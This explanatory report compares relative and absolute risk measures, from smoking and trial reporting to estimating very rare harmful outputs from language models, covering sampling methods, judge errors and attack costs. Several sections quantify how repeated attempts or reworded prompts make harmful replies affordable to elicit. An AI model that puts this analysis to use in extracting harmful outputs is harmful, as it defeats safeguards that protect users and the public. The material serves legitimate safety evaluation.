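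For lung cancer, the difference is the weaker test. Smokers' extra risk over the same period was only about 0.3 percentage points, so a gap of 1.2 points in bad temper would pass. Poole concludes that the ratio is likely to be the more useful test for rare outcomes and the difference for common ones. In one study that Poole cites, the risks were 88% and 34%. Many possible hidden causes would pass the ratio test, where the threshold is 2.6, but few are over 50 percentage points more common in one group than in the other, as the difference test requires.

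Poole also rejects the other two arguments in the 1959 paper. One was that a disease's other causes reduce the apparent ratio, which would make the ratio a good guide to a cause's relative importance. The proof assumed its own conclusion, that smoking multiplies the risk by less in people who are also exposed to another cause. Cornfield and colleagues described this assumption as a requirement that the disease be rare, but Poole gives an example in which it holds for risks of 95% to 99%. The other argument concerned wrongly diagnosed cases. Poole points out that it favours the risk difference, because such errors can shrink the ratio while leaving the difference almost unchanged.

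Poole conjectures that preferring risk ratios and neglecting risk differences delayed the recognition that smoking causes coronary disease. In 1964, the US Surgeon General's advisory committee said it was not clear that smoking caused the extra coronary deaths among smokers. Reports during most of the 1970s called smoking a "cause" of lung cancer but only a "risk factor" for coronary disease, and an unequivocal statement that it causes coronary disease came in 1979. Other doubts could have caused the delay, including doubts raised by how common coronary disease is among people who never smoke.

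The ranking by ratio also depends on whether one counts the men who died of a disease or those who did not. Counting those who did not die of it in a year gives a ratio of about 1.0009 for lung cancer and 1.0037 for coronary disease, so coronary disease ranks first. Cornfield's rule works for lung cancer because it uses the ratio of deaths, which is sensitive when deaths are rare.

### What trial reports should contain

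CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), the current standard for reporting medical trials, is a checklist that many journals endorse. Under the 2025 version, researchers should report both the absolute and the relative effect for any outcome that either happens or doesn't. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, add that each estimate should have a confidence interval, a range that shows how precise it is. They recommend reporting both measures for harms as well as benefits.

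Their model example compares early with delayed treatment. Of the patients treated early, 31.9% died or still depended on oxygen at a set date, compared with 38.2% of those treated later. The report gives a risk ratio of 0.84 (interval 0.75 to 0.93) and a risk difference of 6.3 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 9.9). A reader can see from these figures that the outcome was common and that early treatment prevented it in about one patient in 16.

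Hopewell and colleagues say reports should include the absolute difference because both doctors and lay people overestimate effects when they see only the relative figure. They add that a large ratio for a rare outcome may matter little to public health but still matter to a person at high risk. For a common outcome, even a ratio close to 1 can be important.

The ratio is worth keeping because it tends to vary less between groups of patients. *A methodological survey* cites evidence that relative effects are, on average, more consistent than absolute ones. If a drug halves the risk of death, it prevents 1 death per 100 patients when the baseline risk is 2%, and 10 per 100 when it is 20%. A doctor can multiply a trial's ratio by a patient's own baseline risk, whereas the trial's risk difference applies only to patients with a similar baseline. Researchers have observed this consistency in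 treatments, but it has exceptions and is not mathematically guaranteed.

*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting both relative and absolute measures for trials in which whole hospitals or other groups switch between treatments. Few trials of any kind report both. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* (Hall, Watson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reviews that found only 8% to 20% of trials did so. Those trials were published under older versions of CONSORT, which made the same recommendation.

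*Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* (Rombach, Knight and colleagues, 2020) examined 200 trial reports from January 2019, of which 198 included a statistical analysis. Of those 198, 28% gave only a relative effect, 17% gave only an absolute effect, and 8% gave both with confidence intervals. Another 38% gave no effect size, only a p value, which indicates how surprising the data would be if the treatment did nothing but does not directly measure how large its effect was.

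Habit is one reason studies report only one of the two measures, and statistical software is another. Rombach and colleagues note that the usual methods calculate either a relative or an absolute measure, and that every trial in their sample that reported both used a separate method for each. Hall and colleagues write that the most common method for adjusting results for patients' characteristics produces an odds ratio, while the methods that produce adjusted risk ratios and risk differences often fail to reach a solution.

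Rombach and colleagues suggest a simpler standard, in which a report gives either the relative or the absolute change, along with how often the outcome occurred in each group. Readers then arguably have all the information they need.

### Where the comparison with prompts holds and where it fails

Rombach's suggestion works well for prompts. A report that gives p0 and p1 lets the reader calculate the ratio, the absolute change and the log-ratio, without the difficulty of adjusting for patients' characteristics. The main lesson of the pill scare also applies. "A million times more likely" leaves out the baseline, just as "twice the risk" did, and there is no obvious reason to expect people who overreact to a halved or doubled risk to react more sensibly to a factor of a million.

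The pill users' baseline risk of a clot, 1 in 7,000, is about 140 million times higher than an output probability of one in a trillion, though. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the highest possible ratio is 7,000 for the clots and a trillion for the output. Doctors regard a ratio of 10 as strong evidence of an effect and usually also as a sign that the effect matters to somebody. For prompts, a large ratio is not a reliable sign that the effect matters. A prompt that takes an output from one in a trillion to one in a million has a ratio 500,000 times larger than the pill's, but the doubled risk on the pill added about 140 times as much probability.

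Medical researchers can also count the events they study. In a group of 70,000 women on the older pills, about 10 would have a clot. A one-in-a-trillion output is too rare to count, so researchers have to calculate or extrapolate p0, and any error in p0 makes the ratio wrong too.

Ratios for prompts may generalize less well than ratios for treatments. The evidence that relative treatment effects are fairly consistent comes from patients whose baseline risks differ by perhaps a factor of ten or a hundred. A language model's baseline probabilities can differ by several orders of magnitude even between two wordings of the same request, so a millionfold increase measured for one output is little basis for predicting the increase for another.

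Causation is much easier to establish for prompts than for smoking. Smokers chose to smoke, so Fisher could always propose a hidden trait that explained both the habit and the disease. A researcher can run the same model with and without a prompt and keep everything else the same. Cornfield defended the ratio mainly because it helps rule out hidden causes, and that advantage matters much less when the researcher controls the prompt. It could still matter in records of ordinary use, where people who type a certain phrase may also differ in what they ask for.

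The largest difference is who controls the exposure. Women taking the pill were not trying to get a blood clot. Each woman faced the risk once over a given period, and the average risk was a reasonable guide to how many clots would occur across the country. A person who wants a harmful output from a language model can search for the prompt that makes it most likely, send it thousands of times, and keep the one reply that succeeds. The absolute change in risk would have reassured women in 1995, but the absolute change per reply can greatly understate the chance that this person eventually gets the output.

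## How is a near-zero probability estimated, and how far can it be trusted?

Researchers can calculate the exact probability of one known text, even if it would appear only once in a trillion replies. They have to estimate the probability of a behaviour, and they have checked the leading methods for doing so only down to about one in a billion.

### Scoring a known text

A researcher who already has the text can feed it to the model after the prompt and add up the logprobs of the text's tokens. This takes no longer for a text with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ than for a likely text of the same length. Doing this without the prompt and then with it gives p0, p1 and their ratio, apart from small rounding errors.

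The calculated probability is exact only for that wording. The probability of the behaviour is at least as high, and may be many orders of magnitude higher. Angell and colleagues note that earlier work on forecasting rare harms used the probability of one handcrafted reply as a stand-in for the behaviour, because sampling took too much compute. As in the "U.S. of A." example, the ratio for one wording can also be far larger than the ratio for the behaviour.

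Exact token probabilities are more useful when a single token decides whether the event has happened. Yang and colleagues estimated the probability that a particular token would appear anywhere in a reply of up to 50 tokens. They drew ordinary replies and, at each position before the token had appeared, recorded its probability of coming next. Adding these probabilities along each reply and averaging the sums over many replies gives the probability they wanted, because the token can appear for the first time at only one position. If the token has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ at each of ten positions, the reply's sum is 10⁻⁹ even though the token never appears.

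Using about a million replies from GPT-2, this method estimated the probability of one token at 3.97 × 10⁻⁹, with a standard error of 0.74%. If the researchers had only counted how often the token appeared, a million replies would have had about a 0.4% chance of containing it even once. The method doesn't carry over to harmful advice or wrong answers, because no single token determines whether a reply contains them.

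### Counting hits

The obvious way to estimate a behaviour's probability is by repeated sampling, where we draw many replies, count those that show the behaviour, and divide by the total. This works well for common behaviours, but for rare ones it usually gives zero hits, which is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that a count of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

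It does give an upper limit. If the true probability is p, the chance of seeing no hits in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

With no hits in 10,000 samples, the limit is about 3 in 10,000. That is 300 million times higher than one in a trillion.

An estimate based on only a few hits is still imprecise. One hit in 10,000 samples gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 2.5 in a million to 5.6 in 10,000, which is more than a 200-fold range. For a rare output with probability p, the standard error from n samples is about 1/√(np) as a fraction of p, so reducing it to 10% takes about 100/p samples.

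| True probability | Samples without a hit that bring the upper limit down to it | Samples for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 100 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 3 trillion | 100 trillion |

Yang and colleagues found that GPT-2 takes 0.0046 seconds to produce a ten-token output on one data-centre chip. At that speed, 100 billion outputs would take about 15 years, and 100 trillion would take nearly 15,000 years. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards.

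The ratio is especially hard to estimate when one count is zero. Suppose 10,000 samples with a prompt contain 100 hits and 10,000 samples without it contain none. The ratio of the two counts is undefined. The upper limit for p0 implies that the true ratio is probably at least about 33, but the data put no upper limit on it. Some analysts add half a hit to each count to avoid dividing by zero, which here gives a ratio of 201. This result depends mostly on the number of samples. If analysts drew a million samples in each condition, and the hit rate with the prompt stayed the same while there were still no hits without it, the same correction would give a ratio of about 20,000.

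Uncertainty about p0 has little effect on the absolute change. In the example, the change is about 1 percentage point, and this uncertainty can lower it by at most about 0.03 points. When neither prompt produces a hit in 10,000 samples, the ratio could have any value, but the two upper limits imply that the probability has probably not changed by more than 3 in 10,000 in either direction.

### Importance sampling

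Importance sampling addresses the shortage of hits by drawing replies from a second model, the proposal model, which produces the behaviour more often. It then corrects for this by giving each hit less weight, depending on how much more likely the reply was under the proposal model than under the original.

Let p(x) be the probability of a text x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the proposal model. Let h(x) be 1 if the text counts as the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The behaviour probability is a sum over all possible texts:

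behaviour probability = sum of p(x) × h(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

behaviour probability = sum of q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

The second sum is the average of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x) over texts drawn from the proposal model. A researcher can therefore estimate it by drawing N texts from that model, adding up the weights p(x) / q(x) of the hits, and dividing by N. Both p(x) and q(x) are string probabilities, which are easy to calculate once the text exists.

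In this invented example, a behaviour can be worded in only two ways, which together have a probability of one in a million. The table shows two possible proposal models.

| Text | Original model | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 0.0000001 | 0.05 | 0.000002 | 0.5 | 0.0000002 |
| Wording B | 0.0000009 | 0.45 | 0.000002 | 0.00001 | 0.09 |
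| All other texts | 0.999999 | 0.5 | not counted | 0.49999 | not counted |

A thousand samples from the balanced proposal contain about 500 hits, each with a weight of 0.000002. The weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by the 1,000 samples gives the correct probability, one in a million, with a standard error of about 3%. A thousand samples from the original model would have had a one in a thousand chance of containing a hit.

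The lopsided proposal produces the behaviour just as often, but nearly always as wording A, which the original model hardly uses. In about 99 of every 100 runs of a thousand samples, A appears some 500 times and B never appears, so the estimate is one in ten million, a tenth of the true value. In the remaining run, B appears once, and its enormous weight makes the estimate about 90 times too high. The average over very many runs is still correct, so statisticians call the method unbiased. But someone who ran the experiment five times would probably get five similar estimates, all ten times too low.

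Yang and colleagues call this fault under-coverage and split the error into two parts to show where it comes from. If r is the share of the proposal's outputs that are hits, then:

(standard error / true probability)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

D measures how much the proposal distorts the relative frequencies of the wordings within the behaviour. It is zero for the balanced proposal and about 40,000 for the lopsided one. Training a proposal model to produce more hits helps by raising r, but it can also raise D, and the harm from that can far outweigh the benefit. D is also hard to measure because the texts that contribute most to it are missing from the sample.

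Length makes the problem worse, because small differences at each token compound. If a proposal makes each of 50 tokens 10% more likely than the original model does, it makes the whole text 117 times as likely. The proposal must also give a nonzero probability to every qualifying text that the original model could produce. Angell and colleagues guarantee this by blending some of the original model's probabilities into the proposal at each token, or by switching back to the original model after the opening tokens.

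### Estimates over random inputs

Wu and Hilton defined the problem that much of the later work took up, although their own question was slightly different. Their models used greedy decoding, so all the randomness came from the input. They wanted to know how often a random input, such as a string of English words or fragments of Python code, would make the model choose a particular token.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested three small models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random input. The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to get reference values, then picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,000 runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

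Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that made the target token more likely. Another, quadratic logit decomposition, did not need any inputs that produced the token. It split the model's internal state for each input into two parts, then recombined parts from different inputs as though the two parts were independent. This turned 65,000 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counted how many of those would produce the token.

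Importance sampling did best. On the four-layer model, the better of its two versions had a typical error of about a factor of 5, compared with about 9 for the recombination method and 14 for guessing the same constant every time. Errors would be larger in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which are unknown outside a test. Some adjustment was necessary because many of the raw estimates were zero, for which their scoring rule is undefined.

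Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same benchmark with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. They found that the importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens, because the search found no input that produced the token. They also introduced a method based on splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ might become nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of following from the last.

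When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more, the recombination method did better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is a reasonable safeguard for someone worried about a harmful output, but overestimating p0 makes the ratio too small.

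Even the reference values are imprecise for the smallest probabilities. Parulekar and Liu calculate that a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, giving a relative standard error of 48%. This is still small compared with the errors of the methods being tested.

### Estimates for a fixed prompt

The baseline probability p0 concerns the replies to one prompt, so the more relevant studies hold the prompt fixed and let the output vary.

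Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful reply to each of their 313 requests. They built their proposal models by steering: they took the average difference between a model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, and added a multiple of it while the model was writing. For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 steered replies with the count from 10,000 ordinary ones. The two mostly agreed, and importance sampling reached a given accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

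The comparison left out every request for which the 10,000 ordinary replies contained no hits, so the lowest probability it could test was one in 10,000. The paper nevertheless lists an estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, on one request. That estimate is doubtful because the true probability could be far higher. Importance sampling gives an estimate this low when the steered model's harmful replies are ones the original model would almost never write, but Phi-4 may have a more natural way of giving a harmful answer that the steered model rarely uses. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request is 0.0, which can't be literally true because softmax never gives a text a probability of zero.

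In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories would write something very hard to read, without building a separate proposal model. Their program started with a 100-token story, cut it at a random point and had the model write a new ending. It then accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that favoured hard-to-read text. The program repeated this hundreds of thousands of times, gradually strengthening the preference, and produced many examples of very rare stories. The researchers then reweighted these to recover their original probabilities. The basic method needs only the model's outputs, so outsiders could use it on a commercial model, whereas steering requires access to the model's internals.

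Some of the estimates were for events several orders of magnitude rarer than about four million ordinary samples could reveal, so there was nothing to compare them with. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of their runs, some of the estimates for the rarest stories changed by nearly their own size, and they describe these estimates only as "likely of the right order of magnitude".

The least readable of the rare stories often repeated a syllable dozens of times, and the model gave them surprisingly high probabilities. A researcher who lists the wordings of a behaviour by hand could easily fail to think of the ones that contribute most to its total probability.

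Yang and colleagues tested this method on tokens whose probabilities they knew from the position-by-position calculation. It gave 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ for a token with a probability of 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, and was within a factor of two for one at 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. For three rarer tokens, the rarest at about 10⁻⁸, it found no hits among 128,000 texts and returned zero. They did not tune the settings for each token, and doing so might improve the estimates, but they warn that a run can miss the event entirely and still pass standard convergence checks.

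Their own method retrains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, while penalising the copy for drifting too far from the original. Retraining needs only a rough signal of how to adjust the model, such as the probability of the target token at each step, whereas steering needs examples of the behaviour, which are hard to find when it is extremely rare. For one token with a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ in the original model, the retrained copy produced the token in 26% of outputs, and the method estimated the original probability as 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

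They tested 319 events on GPT-2 and on Gemma-2, a larger model from Google, with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. On average across GPT-2 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Each estimate used 128 samples, after training on 38,400. The errors on Gemma-2 were larger. Using more samples improved the estimates, and for 50-token outputs from GPT-2 with probabilities just below 10⁻⁷, about 1,100 samples brought 95% of estimates within a factor of ten. Plain sampling would need about 92 million samples to do the same.

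The advantage was smaller for harder events. When the event required three different words in any order, the method reduced the number of samples needed by at most 196-fold, or 11-fold after accounting for training. For a combination that already appeared in 0.66% of outputs, retraining took about 150 times as much computation as plain sampling. The method was also less accurate when the training signal did not match the event exactly, which would be normal for something as loosely defined as harmful advice.

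These are the strongest checks available for a fixed prompt, but a baseline of one in a trillion is about a thousand times rarer than the rarest event they include. Some evidence suggests that accuracy gets worse at lower probabilities. In a separate illustration by Yang and colleagues, repeated estimates for a token with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰ were widely scattered and mostly too low.

### What an error in the baseline does

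Suppose a prompt raises a probability from p0, one in a trillion, to p1, one in a million, and that p1 is known exactly but the estimate of p0 may be too high or too low by a factor of 16.

| Estimate of p0 | Ratio | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 16 million | about one in a million |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 million | about one in a million |
| 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 63,000 | about one in a million |

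The ratio ranges from 63,000 to 16 million, while the absolute change varies by less than 0.002%. Under-coverage usually leads to underestimates of p0, which inflate the ratio. A factor of 16 is also optimistic, because it comes from much more common events and a test in which the researchers knew exactly what they were looking for.

If the estimate of p1 is 16 times too high, so are the ratio and the absolute change. If p0 and p1 both have errors of this size, and the errors are independent, the ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of 50. The absolute change depends almost entirely on p1 when p0 is much smaller, so somebody who needs only the absolute change can spend nearly all their effort on p1 and just confirm that p0 is much smaller. If p1 is one in a million, plain sampling can estimate it with a 10% standard error from about 100 million replies.

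### When the judge is wrong

All of this assumes that hits are easy to recognise, as they are for a single token. For harmfulness, a judge model decides which outputs count as hits, and Angell and colleagues list the judge's mistakes as a limitation of their work.

If the judge wrongly flags some harmless replies, the measured rate is:

measured rate = p × (share of real cases flagged) + (1 − p) × (share of other replies flagged)

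Suppose the judge catches every real case but also flags one harmless reply in 1,000. If a prompt raises the true probability from one in a trillion to one in a million, the measured rate rises from 0.001000000001 to 0.001000999. That is an increase by a factor of about 1.001, although the true probability rose by a factor of a million.

In principle, subtracting one rate from the other removes most of the false alarms and leaves the absolute change of 0.000000999, but random variation in the number of false alarms would hide it. A researcher would need about eight billion replies from each prompt to get the standard error down to half of the true change. The subtraction also works only if the judge makes mistakes equally often with both prompts. If the new prompt changes the style of the replies and the false-alarm rate goes from 0.10% to 0.11%, that alone creates an apparent increase 100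 times larger than the real one.

Missed cases distort the ratio less than false alarms do. A judge that raises no false alarms but catches only 80% of real cases, both with and without the prompt, gives the right ratio but an absolute change that is 20% too small.

Importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's replies, so it does not correct the judge's mistakes. A person can reread the ten or so replies flagged by mistake among 10,000, but a billion replies would contain about a million false alarms. Counting flagged replies can measure a baseline of one in a trillion only if the judge's false-alarm rate is well below one in a trillion.

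### When decoding removes the output

An estimate holds only for the decoding settings used to produce it. Angell and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, as did Dorman and colleagues, but a deployed system may use other settings.

Truncation makes a behaviour's probability exactly zero if every wording of it contains at least one token that the system would drop at that point. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ from the full distribution would then be wrong for the deployed system, however many samples it was based on.

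Truncation can also make a rare text more likely. If the system keeps exactly 90% of the probability at each step, it divides the probability of every surviving token by 0.9. A 40-token text made up entirely of surviving tokens is then about 68 times as likely as under the full distribution. When a behaviour can be worded in many ways, truncation may remove some wordings and make others more likely, so the behaviour's total probability can rise or fall.

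For importance sampling, the remedy is to calculate p(x) with the deployed settings, which gives any text containing a dropped token a weight of zero. The proposal model must still be able to produce every text that the deployed system can. If the researcher also truncates the proposal, it may drop tokens that the deployed system keeps, and the estimate will omit every text containing them.

When truncation sets a token's probability to zero, that zero holds only for the prompt and settings that produced it. A small change to the prompt can lift the token just above the cutoff, and its sampling probability then jumps from zero to perhaps several percent, even if its softmax probability has barely changed.

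## How many attempts or users make a one-in-a-million output likely to occur?

A one-in-a-million output is more likely than not to appear within about 700,000 attempts, and almost certain to appear within a few million. One person with a program and a few thousand dollars can make 700,000 attempts, and a popular chatbot receives that many queries in less than half a minute.

### Expected counts and the chance of at least one

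If each of n replies has a probability p of containing the output, the average number of occurrences is:

expected count = n × p

If the replies are independent, the chance of no occurrences is (1 − p)ⁿ, as before, so the chance of at least one is:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is tiny, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−np), so it depends only on the expected count.

| Number of replies | Chance at p0 = 10⁻¹² | Chance at p1 = 10⁻⁶ |
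|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 in a million | 95% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | almost 100% |
| 1 trillion | 63% | almost 100% |

An output with an expected count of one may still never appear. In a million replies, with a one-in-a-million chance per reply, the output fails to appear 37% of the time, appears once 37% of the time, and appears more than once 26% of the time. Angell and colleagues discuss a service with a million queries a day and the same probability of harm in a footnote. They correctly give an average of one harmful output a day, but also treat 1 as an approximation for the chance of at least one. Multiplying the number of replies, n, by the probability per reply, p, approximates that chance only when n × p is far below 1.

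The number of replies also changes how large the prompt's effect looks. For one reply, the prompt multiplies the chance of seeing the output by a million. For a trillion replies, it raises the chance from 63% to nearly 100%, a ratio of only 1.6. The absolute change is greatest at an intermediate number of replies:

n = ln(p1 / p0) / (p1 − p0)

This number is the log-ratio divided by the absolute change, or about 13.8 million replies. With that many replies, the output has a 99.9999% chance of appearing at least once with the prompt and a 0.0014% chance without it.

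### What a first success costs

Someone who keeps trying until the output appears needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost is:

expected cost of a first success = cost per attempt / p

Half a cent per attempt is a realistic price. GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range model OpenAI launched in July 2026, costs $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to 0dev's *OpenAI Models Reach 1 Billion Active Users and 2 Million Enterprises*. At those rates, a 200-token prompt and an 800-token reply cost half a cent in total.

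At one in a trillion, the expected cost of a first success is $5 billion. At one in a million, it is $5,000, which many individuals could afford. The cost falls by the same factor as the probability rises, but that ratio alone does not determine whether a success is affordable. After the same millionfold increase from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁹, the expected cost would still be $5 million.

The cost depends heavily on luck. About half of the people who tried this would succeed before spending $3,500, while one in 20 would still not have succeeded after spending $15,000. If most failed attempts are short refusals, typically 30 tokens long, the average could be much lower, at about 0.04 cents per attempt and $380 for a first success.

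### When persistence fails

These costs assume that the attempts are independent. Under greedy decoding, a million attempts with the same prompt are worth little more than one.

Sampling the replies at random does not fully solve the problem if the user is unsure how well a prompt works. Suppose that one prompt in 100 produces the output with a probability of one in 10,000, the other 99 never produce it, and the user cannot tell them apart. The average probability is one in a million. A user who picks one prompt and repeats it a million times has about a 1% chance of success, because that prompt probably never produces the output. A user who picks a prompt at random for each of the million attempts has a 63% chance. Both users average one success, but the first gets about 100 in the rare case that the chosen prompt works and none otherwise.

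The provider may also block the user. If each failed attempt carries a probability b of losing access, the chance of succeeding first is about:

p / (p + b)

With b at one in 1,000, a user has about a 0.1% chance of getting a one-in-a-million output before losing access, and about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a one-in-a-trillion output. Blocking makes both chances small but leaves the ratio between them almost unchanged. It does not restrict someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

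Finally, the user has to recognise success. Reading a million replies at ten seconds each takes about 2,800 hours, which would cost far more than $5,000 at any ordinary wage. A program can do the checking if success is easy to test, such as whether a piece of code runs. Advice that the user doesn't already understand is much harder to check. An automatic judge that wrongly marks one reply in 1,000 as a success would produce about 1,000 false successes for every real one.

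Rewording a prompt can cost far less than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had a language model write 25 versions of each harmful request. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.19 with the rewording that had the highest estimate. At half a cent per attempt, the expected cost of getting a harmful reply falls from about $5,400 to less than three cents. The estimate for the original wording is uncertain, and choosing the highest of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate the improvement. But when the researchers sampled replies in the ordinary way to the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful replies did appear sooner.

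### How often the output appears across a whole service

Most users are not trying to produce a rare output, but a large service has so many users that the output may appear anyway. The chance that it appears depends on the total number of queries from all users.

ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. VentureBeat reported more than 3 billion that August. The total is probably higher now. Southern (2026), in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says*, reports that ChatGPT's "search-like" queries alone equal about a fifth of Google's volume. That would be about 2.7 billion a day, based on PPC Land's figure of about 13.7 billion daily Google searches, which uses data from January 2025. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search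 Volume*, reports that OpenAI's Adam Fry also said ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in two months.

The examples below use 2.5 billion queries a day, and their counts rise in proportion to the volume. The exposure share, s, is the fraction of queries that contain the prompt under study. With N queries a day:

occurrences with the prompt = N × s × p1

occurrences if nobody used the prompt = N × p0

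If one in ten million of the 2.5 billion daily queries contains the prompt, it appears in 250 queries a day. With a one-in-a-million chance each, those queries produce the output 0.00025 times a day, or about once every 11 years. Without the prompt, the chance is one in a trillion per query, but the rest of the 2.5 billion queries still produce the output about 0.0025 times a day, or once every 13 months. The prompt makes the output a million times likelier, but users would encounter it about ten times as often in queries without the prompt, because so few queries contain it.

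The two sources contribute equally when N × s × p1 = N × p0, which gives:

break-even exposure share = p0 / p1

The break-even share is 1 divided by the ratio, regardless of the number of queries. For a millionfold increase, it is one query in a million, or 2,500 of the service's daily queries.

| Exposure share | Prompted queries a day | Occurrences a day with the prompt | Share of all occurrences |
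|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 2.5 | 0.0000025 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 250 | 0.00025 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 2,500 | 0.0025 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 250,000 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 25 million | 25 | 99.99% |

A prompt can pass the break-even share quickly. One person could use a program to send 2,500 queries in an hour, and a developer could add the prompt to every query from a popular app. If every query on the service contained the prompt, the output would appear about 2,500 times a day. How much that matters depends on how harmful each occurrence is.

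### The same calculation in epidemiology

Epidemiologists use a similar calculation to estimate how many cases of a disease would disappear if nobody were exposed to its cause. The population attributable fraction is the excess over the baseline divided by the total. With s as the share of people exposed and R as the risk ratio:

population attributable fraction = s × (R − 1) / [1 + s × (R − 1)]

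The fraction of expected occurrences attributable to the prompt reaches one half when the exposure share s is 1 / (R − 1), where R is the ratio by which the prompt raises the output's probability. For a large R, this is almost exactly the break-even share. For a millionfold increase and an exposure share of one in ten million, the fraction is 9%.

Like the ratio, the fraction leaves out the baseline. In the 1958 smoking figures, the risk ratio was 10.7 for lung cancer and 1.7 for coronary disease. If half of a population smoked, and smoking caused both associations entirely, smoking would account for about 83% of lung cancer deaths but only 26% of coronary deaths. By the same figures, though, it would cause nearly four times as many coronary deaths as lung cancer deaths. Similarly, a prompt could account for 99% of an output's occurrences while producing only one every four days.

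The service calculation also uses a single p0 for all queries, although a request for help with a weapon is more likely to lead to dangerous instructions than a request for a recipe. The correct p0 is the average over all queries without the prompt, and a few unusual queries may account for nearly all of it. If one ordinary query in a million had a one in 1,000 chance of producing the output, and the others had no chance, the average would be one in a billion. That is 1,000 times the p0 in the table, and it would raise the prompt's break-even share to one query in 1,000.

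### Forecasting the worst of many queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the effect of these unusual queries from a small test. A developer might test a model on a few hundred or thousand queries before releasing it to users who will send billions.

Their starting point is a query's elicitation probability, which is the behaviour probability of the replies to that query. Most tests draw one reply per query and record only whether the behaviour appeared. The elicitation probability also shows how close a query came to producing it. For n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ (here the small numbers label queries), they define two main measures:

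worst-query risk = the largest of p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ... × (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once. If every query has the same probability of producing the behaviour, the earlier formula gives the aggregate risk.

Aggregate risk and worst-query risk can differ greatly. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million probability of producing the output, the aggregate risk is 63% and the worst-query risk is one in a million. If one query has a probability of 63% and the rest have none, both risks are 63%. A developer can find and fix the second problem far more easily. Jones and colleagues found that aggregate risk could be high in their tests even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

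To forecast the worst-query risk, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

They take the ten highest scores from the test and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it. Extending the line gives, for example, the score that only one query in 100,000 should reach. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect a straight line. The largest values from many distributions follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces such a line.

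The line means that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the worst query's negative logprob by a constant factor below 1. The following example uses invented figures, with a factor of 0.75.

| Number of queries | Logprob for the worst query | Worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | −15 | 3 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | −11.25 | 1.3 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | −8.4 | 2 in 10,000 |
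| 1 million | −6.3 | 2 in 1,000 |

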